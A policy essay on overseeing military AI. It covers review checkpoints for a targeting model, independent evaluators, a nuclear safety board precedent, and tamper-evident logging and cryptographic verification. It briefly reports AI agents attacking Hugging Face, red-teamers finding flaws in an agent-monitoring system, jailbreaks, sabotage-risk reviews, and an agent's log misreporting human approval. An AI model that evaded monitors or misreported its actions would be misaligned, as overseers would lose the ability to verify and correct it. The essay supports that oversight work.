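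These records would have helped overseers. An inspector general, for example, could have started with the waivers to see the riskiest systems first. The weakness was that the checks stayed inside the executive branch. The chief AI officer worked for the agency that wanted the system, and the framework did not automatically give Congress copies of waivers. Someone tracked unlawfully by a secret system would probably never have learned that the system was on an inventory.

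The memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the old document as a burden on AI adoption. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new memorandum also rescinded "associated guidance". This presumably includes the 2024 framework, so its prohibitions and waiver rules no longer bind agencies. Many of the forbidden uses would still be illegal under the Constitution or other law, but agencies no longer have to check for a violation before they start.

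EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the new memorandum calls for respecting rights but gives agencies little information on how to do it. That may change, because the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems must issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a 90-day deadline. A fair comparison with the 2024 framework would need the text of that policy.

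The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include a ban on disabling military AI without approval. According to Small Wars Journal, a waiver of the termination requirement can last no more than a year, and the agency must report it to two White House advisers. The same time limit and reporting requirement would suit waivers for untested systems.

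### How bad news failed to reach a decider

A checkpoint with a strict default and a senior decider can still fail if the decider sees the wrong evidence. The A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft that was later canceled, is an example. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, and the Navy ran the project as a special access program. In early 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft programs, and on April 26 he told Congress that the A-12 was going well. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract's price ceiling by more than they could afford.

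Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, investigated how this had happened. He found that before Cheney testified, government analysts had used the companies' own cost reports to project a large overrun, but program managers had passed on a more optimistic picture. Cheney canceled the aircraft in January 1991, after the government had spent more than $2 billion without receiving one.

Secrecy contributed to this because fewer specialists outside the program could see the cost data and question the managers' account. But Beach also blamed a culture in which people were reluctant to report bad news, and unclassified programs have had enormous overruns too. Some people who knew about the warnings had every clearance they needed. Secrecy made their silence more damaging because few others could have told Cheney.

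The same thing could happen with an AI model. The launcher program's manager might tell a senior official that the model is 95 percent accurate without mentioning that all the test footage came from the desert. An outside analyst would ask about the footage, but the manager could refuse to add her to the access list. A checkpoint therefore has to give the deciding official an adviser whom the program can't exclude, and send the test results directly to both of them.

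### A checkpoint for the launcher model

Suppose the Army has used the launcher model on a classified network in the desert for a year and now wants to use it in a forest. The checkpoint below could be part of both the contract and an Army regulation, so that it binds the company and the unit.

Any change in terrain, camera, type of target or human review would trigger a checkpoint review, as would any update that alters the model's results on a fixed set of test images. The company and the unit would each have to report any such change they knew about. Minor updates that don't affect the test results could go ahead without review, because otherwise the decision-maker would have a new file to review every few weeks.

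The evidence would start with the miss rate and false-alarm rate on forest footage. Larger tests measure these rates more precisely. If testers find 20 launchers in the footage and the model misses one, its measured miss rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1 percent to about 25 percent. If it misses 15 out of 300, the measured rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 3 to 8 percent. The Army may not have footage of 300 enemy launchers in a forest, but it can park its own vehicles under trees and photograph them from different angles and in different weather.

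The file should also show that analysts have enough time to check the alerts. If the drones see 10,000 vehicles a day and 1 percent are launchers, a model that misclassifies 5 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles will produce about 590 alerts a day. At two minutes each, checking them takes nearly 20 hours. Two analysts could not do this properly in one shift, even with good written rules. The decision-maker would also need the legal opinion on the new use and any written objection from the company's engineers or the unit's analysts.

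A named general or senior civilian from outside both the program and the unit should make the decision, and that person's budget and promotion should not depend on the model. This official would choose a cleared technical adviser, whom the program manager could not keep off the access list. Cleared testers from outside the program would send their results directly to the official and the adviser.

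The decider would have 21 days from receiving a complete file to make a decision, and could extend this once by 14 days by giving written reasons. The adviser would judge whether the file was complete, because otherwise the program could start the 21-day period with tests missing.

If the deadline passed, the Army could continue using the model in the desert but could not start using it in the forest. I would choose the opposite default from the one for commercial releases because the government both wants this model and controls the pace of the review, and it should not gain from its own delay. In an emergency, the theater commander could approve forest use for 14 days if two analysts confirmed every alert. The commander would have to sign a statement of reasons and send it to the inspector general the same day.

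The decider would sign a record listing the evidence, the conditions of approval and an expiry date no more than a year away. The program, the unit, the company or an engineer who had objected could appeal to the deputy secretary within ten days, and the model would not be used in the forest during the appeal unless the emergency rule applied. The inspector general and the defense committees would receive every decision within a week, including refusals and emergency approvals. If the committees saw 40 approvals in a row, they would have good reason to ask for the files.

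## Independent technical reviewers

A committee that asked for the files behind 40 approvals in a row would receive test results that few of its members or lawyers could check. Suppose the launcher model's file correctly reports 94 percent accuracy on 300 test images (283 of 300). A technical reviewer compares the images with the training data and finds that 200 of them were in it. The model got 198 of those right, but only 85 of the 100 new ones. It will be used on new footage in the field, where it would therefore be wrong about 15 percent of the time. No lawyer could have spotted this problem by reading the file.

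Lawyers can judge how a 15 percent error rate affects the legality of a strike, and legislators can decide whether to keep funding the model. Both first need an accurate error rate from someone who can get the training data and run the model. Senator Rockefeller had no such reviewer in 2003, when he wrote that he could not evaluate the NSA's surveillance program.

### What makes a reviewer independent

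A reviewer who needs a program's goodwill may soften her findings without anyone asking her to. An agency or company that pays for one review can decline to pay for the next, so separate funding reduces this pressure. She also needs protected tenure, a fixed term that officials can cut short only for a reason such as misconduct.

An independent technical reviewer needs access to the model with and without its safeguards, the data behind it, and a record of what it did. The record is necessary because AI agents work through many steps, and their final answers reveal too little about them. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. The reviewer must also choose her own tests, because a program manager could leave out conditions in which the model might fail, such as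 a forest.

The right to publish is the hardest to reconcile with secrecy because no reviewer can have a general right to release classified facts. A reviewer could still be allowed to publish an unclassified conclusion, such as "the reported accuracy does not hold on new footage", without the program's consent. Officials from outside the program would check the text for classified facts and would have to identify the one that justified each deletion.

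### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the U.S. government's main public tester of frontier models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its early work showed some independence from the companies. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company had volunteered. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the tests found jailbreaks could make the model give "answers that should have been prevented".

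CAISI's agreements give it access to models before and after release, which is more than most outsiders get. But the agreements are voluntary, and neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on what it finds. Its budget is $10 million a year, while each of the four AI developers that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 could earn up to $200 million from a single deal.

The center's leaders have had no protection. In April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, announced the May testing agreements. Fall resigned within months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

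In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order on frontier models. White House officials had already made it take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center had still not resumed publishing in November, three months after officials completed the framework, although a temporary halt might have made sense while they decided which cyber results were too dangerous to release.

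The White House has also moved closer to running the center. In October it planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

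The case for the change is reasonable. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and supporters think the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June is some evidence for their view. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Fall was briefed on what the Mythos model could do and that his office seems to have tested it days before the suspension, but that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Testers who worked closer to the president's advisers might have had more influence.

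However, an informal reporting line lets those advisers influence findings without leaving a record. The center could brief the White House every day and still publish on its own authority. Congress could help by giving the director a fixed term and requiring any official who blocks a report to explain why in writing. More money alone would not fix this, nor would industry support. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and backing, which may reflect respect for its work, but the companies the center tests also have an interest in who does the testing.

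### The auditors promised in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised another kind of review when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company is supposed to monitor its models and have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

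Under the deadlines agreed on December 3, a company must form the internal team and hire its auditor a month before its minimum internal controls are due, so it may not yet have decided what the auditor should check. According to CNA, the White House also said the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for audits, names no auditors, and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it had helped design. It could also agree to a narrow scope, and customers might then mistake its favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain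 from stricter rules, but she is right about these omissions.

A board committee has an advantage over outside evaluators because a board can replace the chief executive. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the accord does not require them to show audit reports to Congress or the public. The accord also covers only some of the military's suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, half of the eight companies that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May, did not sign.

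### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

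The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 were better than those early demands. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to these as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Newer evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

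In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people will certainly miss things, but a tiny team with good access can find serious flaws. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

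METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free model access and usage, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August it said that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing a company's favor more easily than losing access. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

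When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it read the unredacted version and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence. Readers could not see the evidence, but they knew which claims they were taking on trust. This practice would work well for classified reviews, where a cleared reviewer could mark which of her public conclusions rested on classified tests.

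### Who could see classified uses

Even an evaluator inside an AI company would see little of what the military does with the company's models. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, and a government agency that uses a model is a customer. The most sensitive records are on the government's own networks anyway. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels, from public to "internally siloed" (METR, 2026), but a private policy cannot replace a government clearance.

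A firm can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, and the Pentagon's security agency then investigates the firm. An auditor hired under the accord would therefore probably depend on sponsorship from either the developer paying it or the agency whose conduct it wanted to examine. The program would also decide whether the auditor had a need to know. Faculty, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, is a British firm owned by Accenture, and foreign-owned firms must also agree to special safeguards before they can hold a facility clearance.

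CAISSI faces fewer obstacles, since its staff already work for the government and its May agreements support testing in classified settings. But these tests measure a model's capabilities and don't show what officials ask it to do. When the administration renamed the center in 2025, it assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Neither task gives CAISSI a right to the Pentagon's records. The Pentagon's inspector general has that right and could borrow CAISSI's testers to examine a classified tool and sample its logs. The inspector general's office should pay for their time so that the program can't end the review by refusing to fund it.

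### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has six to eight times CAISSI's budget, depending on whether one uses Transformer's figure or the Associated Press's, and more than three times its staff. The difference shows in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which, according to Transformer, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported flaws privately, but outsiders have no way to know.

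The British institute is also close to the head of government, but this has not stopped it from publishing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, whom the government appointed in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave combined results from tests of more than 30 models, so readers could follow the technology's progress without seeing details of each company's product.

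The British institute, though, has little more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could replace its leaders or stop its reports. It has no regulatory powers and depends on developers to hand over their models. There is also no public evidence that it can inspect how the British military or intelligence agencies use a model after the test.

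### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The fullest precedent for public safety review of secret work comes from nuclear weapons. By the 1980s the U.S. Department of Energy ran the plants that made the weapons and also judged whether those plants were safe. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to give a second opinion. The President fills its five seats for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. Members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to one party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors.

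Congress funds the board directly, recently at about $40 million a year. Its engineers hold the clearances needed to enter the plants and read classified designs, and it can subpoena witnesses and documents. It also stations inspectors at several of the main sites and publishes their short weekly reports. By law, the board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it can see the weapons information it needs to judge a plant.

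When the board finds a serious hazard, it sends the energy secretary a draft recommendation for comment. It then sends a final version and publishes all but any classified parts. The secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation in writing, and the board can extend that by another 45. If the secretary accepts, he or she must send the board a plan for carrying it out. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat its advice, and the secretary must then publish a final decision and explain it to Congress. If the danger is imminent or severe, the board sends the recommendation to the President. The board can't fine anyone, close a plant or order a repair.

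The board can tell people who live near a weapons laboratory about a danger to them without revealing how the laboratory makes parts for nuclear weapons. In a public recommendation in October 2009, it warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium facility could expose people outside the laboratory to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the department's safety guideline. The department accepted the recommendation and began work to reduce the risk.

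The department tried to narrow the board's access in May 2018 with a directive called Order 140.1. It allowed officials to withhold drafts and internal deliberations and told contractors to go through the department before answering the board. It also defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers inside. The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute and held public hearings. In December 2019, Congress changed the law to require "prompt and unfettered access" and made clear that the board's work covers workers' safety. The department revised the order in 2020, but the two sides did not sign an agreement on how to work together until 2022.

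The board won because it had a statute to cite, hearings where it could complain, and allies in Congress. CAISSI had none of these protections when officials stopped its reports. But the board, like the privacy board, is vulnerable because a president can leave its seats empty. By late 2025 it had fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum.

### What would carry over to AI

An AI board for national security could likewise have cleared staff, a separate budget, and the power to publish recommendations that officials must answer. If it found that the Army had tested the launcher model only in the desert, it could publicly recommend that the defense secretary require new tests before any move to different terrain. The secretary could refuse, but would have to sign the refusal. The board could also supply the technical adviser for a review checkpoint, because the program under review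 would have no say over the board's staff.

An AI board would also benefit from a limited remit like the nuclear board's. It could assess whether a targeting tool works and whether people really check its alerts, and leave commanders to decide what to attack. The Pentagon would then find it harder to claim that the board was interfering in a war.

The timetable would have to be shorter for an AI board. If a secretary took 45 days to answer and another 90 to write a plan, a developer that updates its model every month would have released four new versions by then. On urgent problems, the board would need an answer within a week or two. It should also focus on lasting practices, such as the choice of test footage, so that a model update doesn't make its recommendations obsolete.

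Nuclear inspectors also know where to go, because plutonium plants are large, expensive and few. An agency can install a copy of a model on another classified server in an afternoon, so an AI board could not do its job without a complete list of classified systems. The administration appears to have dropped the requirement to keep such a list when it rescinded the 2024 framework. And because AI companies own their models, while the Energy Department owns its weapons plants, the law would have to give the board rights against the developers or require every contract to do so.

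The safety standard is the hardest part to transfer. The nuclear board could compare the projected dose at Los Alamos with a limit that engineers had already accepted. No comparable limit exists for an AI agent on a military network, and Kapoor points out that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even those that only book flights. At first, an AI board would have to rely on narrower comparisons, such as whether a model does better than trained analysts on the same footage. It also couldn't publish as much as the nuclear board does. The nuclear board could tell people near Los Alamos their risk without revealing a secret, but the details of a targeting model's failures often have to stay classified.

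In June, Amodei proposed a stronger regulator for commercial models, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and an agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder. That power makes sense for a product that millions of people can buy. For military use, Congress is more likely to approve a board that can only make recommendations, and such a board would not have to overrule a commander.

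Its members could also argue, as the privacy board's dismissed members could, that the Supreme Court's June ruling on removals does not cover a body that gives no orders. If that argument failed, Congress could put the reviewers inside GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the President. They would then have more secure tenure than any reviewer in the executive branch, but the intelligence agencies would resist them as they already resist GAO's auditors.

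## Records that let reviewers verify use without publishing secrets

Even a reviewer with secure tenure and every clearance can't check how the Army used the launcher model unless someone recorded that use. The record also has to be hard to alter, because the people with the most reason to change it often run the computers that hold it. Cryptography can help with this, and some methods also let an agency prove facts about a secret record to people who aren't allowed to read it.

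### Reconstructing one alert

Suppose the model flagged a truck as a launcher, an analyst confirmed the alert, and a strike killed the driver. A reviewer would need seven records to work out what happened.

| Record | What the reviewer can learn from it | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the Army ran the version that testers approved | The server that loads the model |
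| Instructions | Whether someone told the model to flag more vehicles than usual | A gateway that every request passes through |
| Inputs | Which footage the model analyzed | The archive that stores the drone footage |
| Outputs | What the model flagged and how confident it was | The gateway |
| Tool use | Whether the model searched other databases or sent coordinates anywhere | The systems that received the requests |
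| Human approval | Who confirmed the alert, when, and after seeing what | The analysts' sign-in system |
| Legal authority | Which order and legal opinion covered the use | The agency's lawyers |

The last column matters because a system's own account of its actions is weak evidence. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) invents a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window. But a separate server issues the firm's permissions, and its complete log has no approval for that email, so the claim is false.

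Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about how a system is used until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. "An analyst confirms every alert" is too vague. A checkable version would be "For every alert in March, the sign-in system holds an analyst's confirmation made before anyone acted on the alert, as version 3 of the unit's rules requires." One genuine exception would disprove this claim, but proving it requires a complete record. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao calls the claim undecidable, and the auditor has to name that record.

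Missing records are a problem in secret programs. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general set out to review a sample of 29 FBI applications for secret surveillance orders, but the bureau could not find the supporting documents for four of them, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). An auditor who skipped those four applications would have rewarded the FBI for losing the documents.

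### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, but an outsider could guess the contents of a short record, such as "alert 12 approved", and check the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, the software adds a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeps that number secret.

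A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The analyst's system signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the record has not changed since. A signature does not prove that the record is true, or that the analyst was the person using his login.

In an append-only log, users can add entries but not change or remove old ones. The usual way to enforce this is to put the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If someone edits entry 400, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 401. But an administrator who controls the whole log can edit entry 400 and recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, acknowledges that only a hash stored somewhere else would expose this.

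A Merkle tree makes it practical to check single entries in a very large log. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the A and B hashes together and the C and D hashes together, and then hashes those two results into one, called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the program gives the reviewer entry C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. She recomputes the root from these and compares it with the official one, without seeing the other three entries.

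Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to 1,048,576, so about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, prove that an entry is in a log of a million. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. This technology is mature. *Right to History* (2026) describes how Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for secure websites' certificates, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates.

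Suppose the launcher program publishes the root hash of its classified log every midnight. A year later, an inspector general recomputes the root for the day of the strike from that log. If anyone has changed, removed or inserted a record since that midnight, the two roots will not match. The public sees only 64 meaningless characters a day and learns nothing about the footage, the targets or the number of alerts. Someone could still falsify a record before midnight, so publishing hourly would be safer.

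Publishing a root reveals that a log exists, which is a problem for a special access program that the Pentagon doesn't acknowledge. The department could combine the roots of all its programs into one larger tree and publish only the top hash. It could also give the root to an inspector general. It shouldn't keep the root to itself because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people would still have to trust the operator.

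A complete log would be a valuable target for spies, so the program can't keep its contents forever. In the aiAuthZ design, the operator can permanently erase the encrypted contents of old entries while their hashes stay in the chain. A later reviewer can still confirm what the system decided but can't see the details behind the decision. The program should therefore schedule erasure well after the last possible review.

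### How many records to inspect

Software can check simple rules on every record, such as whether an analyst took at least 30 seconds. Other checks need human judgment, and a reviewer can't read a million records, so she has to take a random sample.

Let *p* be the share of records that are violations, and *d* the probability that the reviewer recognizes a violation when she sees one. The chance that any one record reveals a violation to her is *pd*, so the chance that it does not is 1 − *pd*. For *n* independently drawn records, the chance that none does is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. Her chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

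1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If one record in a thousand is a violation (*p* = 0.001), a reviewer who inspects 3,000 records and recognizes every violation she sees (*d* = 1) has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If she recognizes only half of them (*d* = 0.5), the chance falls to about 78 percent, and she would need to inspect about 6,000 records to get back to 95 percent. At five minutes a record, 3,000 records take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

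The formula depends most on the violations being in the log at all. It also requires that the reviewer draw records at random from the whole log and that each violation be equally easy to recognize. The last condition often won't hold, because someone who breaks the rules deliberately will try to make the record look normal.

The reviewer must choose which records to check, and the program must not learn the choice while it can still change the records. To ensure this, the program first publishes the root of the Merkle tree. The reviewer then draws random entry numbers, and the program has to produce those entries with proofs that match the root.

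Random sampling detects common problems well but often misses rare ones. If only one of a million records shows a grave violation, a random sample of 3,000 has just a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore examine every record connected with a death or a complaint and randomly sample the rest.

Courts already use this kind of sampling. According to PCLOB, when the surveillance court approved new rules in April 2025 for using Section 702 data against drug trafficking, it ordered the government to provide random samples of searches for Americans' information, with the written justifications and results.

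### What the FBI's search records missed

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data show how much good records can help reviewers. Under a 2024 law, the FBI must record each search term that identifies an American, the date, who ran the search, and the facts that justify it. In the first year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as concerning Americans. They found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many of the violations were minor, and 37 were typing errors.

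The lawyers also drew a random sample of 498 searches that the FBI had labeled as *not* concerning Americans. Four were violations, including two searches for Americans that the FBI had mislabeled. A reviewer who relied on the FBI's labels would have missed them.

Requiring a written justification seems to have changed behavior. Among the searches the lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard dropped from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to under 1 percent after the 2024 law. The inspector general attributes the drop partly to the requirement and partly to other reforms. At first, staff could run a search and justify it before opening the results, and some found ways to read the results without writing anything. The FBI closed this loophole in 2023 by requiring the justification before the search. The launcher software could similarly hold each alert until the analyst's confirmation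 is logged.

But these figures leave out a category of searches. An FBI filter tool let agents pick a person from a list of those in contact with a foreign target and read that person's communications. The FBI did not count this as a search, so it did not record these uses as the law required, and nobody audited them. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024 and later told the surveillance court that they had no historical data to check whether such searches were proper. This account comes from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which supports a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

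The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) is more sympathetic, explaining that officials had not seen narrowing a set of results as a separate search and that the FBI now records and restricts the tool's use. Officials may well have made an honest mistake about what counts as a search, but it left the same gap in the records as deliberate concealment would have.

The public still can't read the surveillance court's March 17, 2026 ruling on the filters. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the law required the government to release the ruling or a summary by September 13, but the government had released neither by late October. An official fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance on searches for Americans at 98.9 percent.

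A random sample of the recorded searches, of any size, could not have revealed the filter problem. A Merkle tree could not have revealed it either, because the tree protects only the entries that someone puts in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, states openly that the system is not designed to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

The best remedy is a second record that someone else keeps. In the launcher program, a different office could run the gateway and count every request. If the gateway counted 10,000 requests on a day when the model's log had 9,700, the reviewer would know that 300 were missing from the log. The gateway still wouldn't count requests to a copy of the model on a server that bypassed it, which is another reason to keep a complete list of classified systems.

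### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a reviewer check remotely what software a computer started with. When the computer loads the software, a chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The reviewer then compares this hash with that of the approved version. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the hash can cover the model's weights as well as the software around them.

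Attestation could support the claim that the server that processed the March alerts started with the approved model and logging software. It could also confirm that the server loaded the safeguards OpenAI's contract lets the company run. It does not show what users asked the model to do afterward.

Attestation technology is improving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that attestation needed more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips, mainly because it did not yet work across several graphics processors (GPUs). By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation of chips that protects and attests several linked GPUs. This removes an important obstacle to using attestation for large models, though it doesn't show that attestation works for training runs on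 thousands of chips.

Someone with physical control of a chip may be able to attack it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users have to trust the cloud company to protect the hardware. On a classified network, the agency under review or its contractor often hosts the hardware, so an inspector would need to visit the servers from time to time and check them for tampering.

In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the underlying technology, protected hardware, as the fourth most important area of AI security, three places above auditing protocols. But they valued it for protecting models and data from attackers. Some of the paper's authors also work for companies that sell security audits or monitoring tools.

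### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Army could in principle use one to prove to an uncleared expert that the approved model produced a given alert from the footage in the log, while keeping the model's weights and the footage secret.

Proving a model's runs this way is still too slow for routine use with large models. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A language model needs a new run for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for a preliminary step.

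*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims much greater scale, with a method that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Proofs about how a developer trained a model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources they would require for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations.

The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it relies on weaker assumptions and gives the checker some of the model's weights. If the weights were classified, the checker would need a clearance. It would be simpler for a cleared reviewer to rerun the approved model on the logged footage and see whether it produces the same alert, allowing for small differences between runs.

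Zero-knowledge proofs look more useful for simple statements about the log. The Army might prove that every alert in March has a confirmation from an authorized analyst at least 30 seconds after the alert appeared. The proof would mostly involve comparing times and checking signatures, which should take far less computation per alert than proving a run of the model.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies would post hashes of their documents to a public log. Zero-knowledge proofs would show that each request to a company followed from a judge's order, without revealing the order or the target. The courts could also compute joint statistics without showing each other their own figures. The researchers found their methods fast enough for the whole federal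 judiciary, which has about 900 judges. But according to MIT News, they were still only exploring a prototype with particular judges when they published the design.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, describes how an agency could prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. If the agency had published a hash of the rule beforehand, it could not rewrite the rule after a scandal without being noticed. But the proof would show only that the agency obeyed the rule. With such a system, the NSA could perhaps have proved in 2002 that its warrantless surveillance followed the President's order, but that proof would not have strengthened the order's weak legal basis.

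### OpenAI's offer to overseers

Even good records are of little use to an oversight body that lacks the staff and software to read them. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced plans to give democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI credits over the following year. It also plans to test tools that help authorized reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a government decision. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and the findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible".

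The money is significant in this field, at half of CAISSI's yearly budget. Leaving the evidence with the oversight body is also right, because OpenAI would otherwise learn what its customer's inspectors were investigating.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sells AI to the agencies these bodies oversee. It could lose business if an inspector general finds that officials misused its model or that the model failed. Even if the company tampers with nothing, its tools might be better at finding officials' mistakes than its own model's because of what its engineers chose to build first. An inspector who uses one OpenAI model to review the work of another may also miss errors that both tend to make.

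Part of the gift is credits for OpenAI's own products, so an oversight body could come to depend on the company and later have to pay for its products. OpenAI is also trying to win the government as a customer. Three weeks later, it announced free licenses and half-price usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

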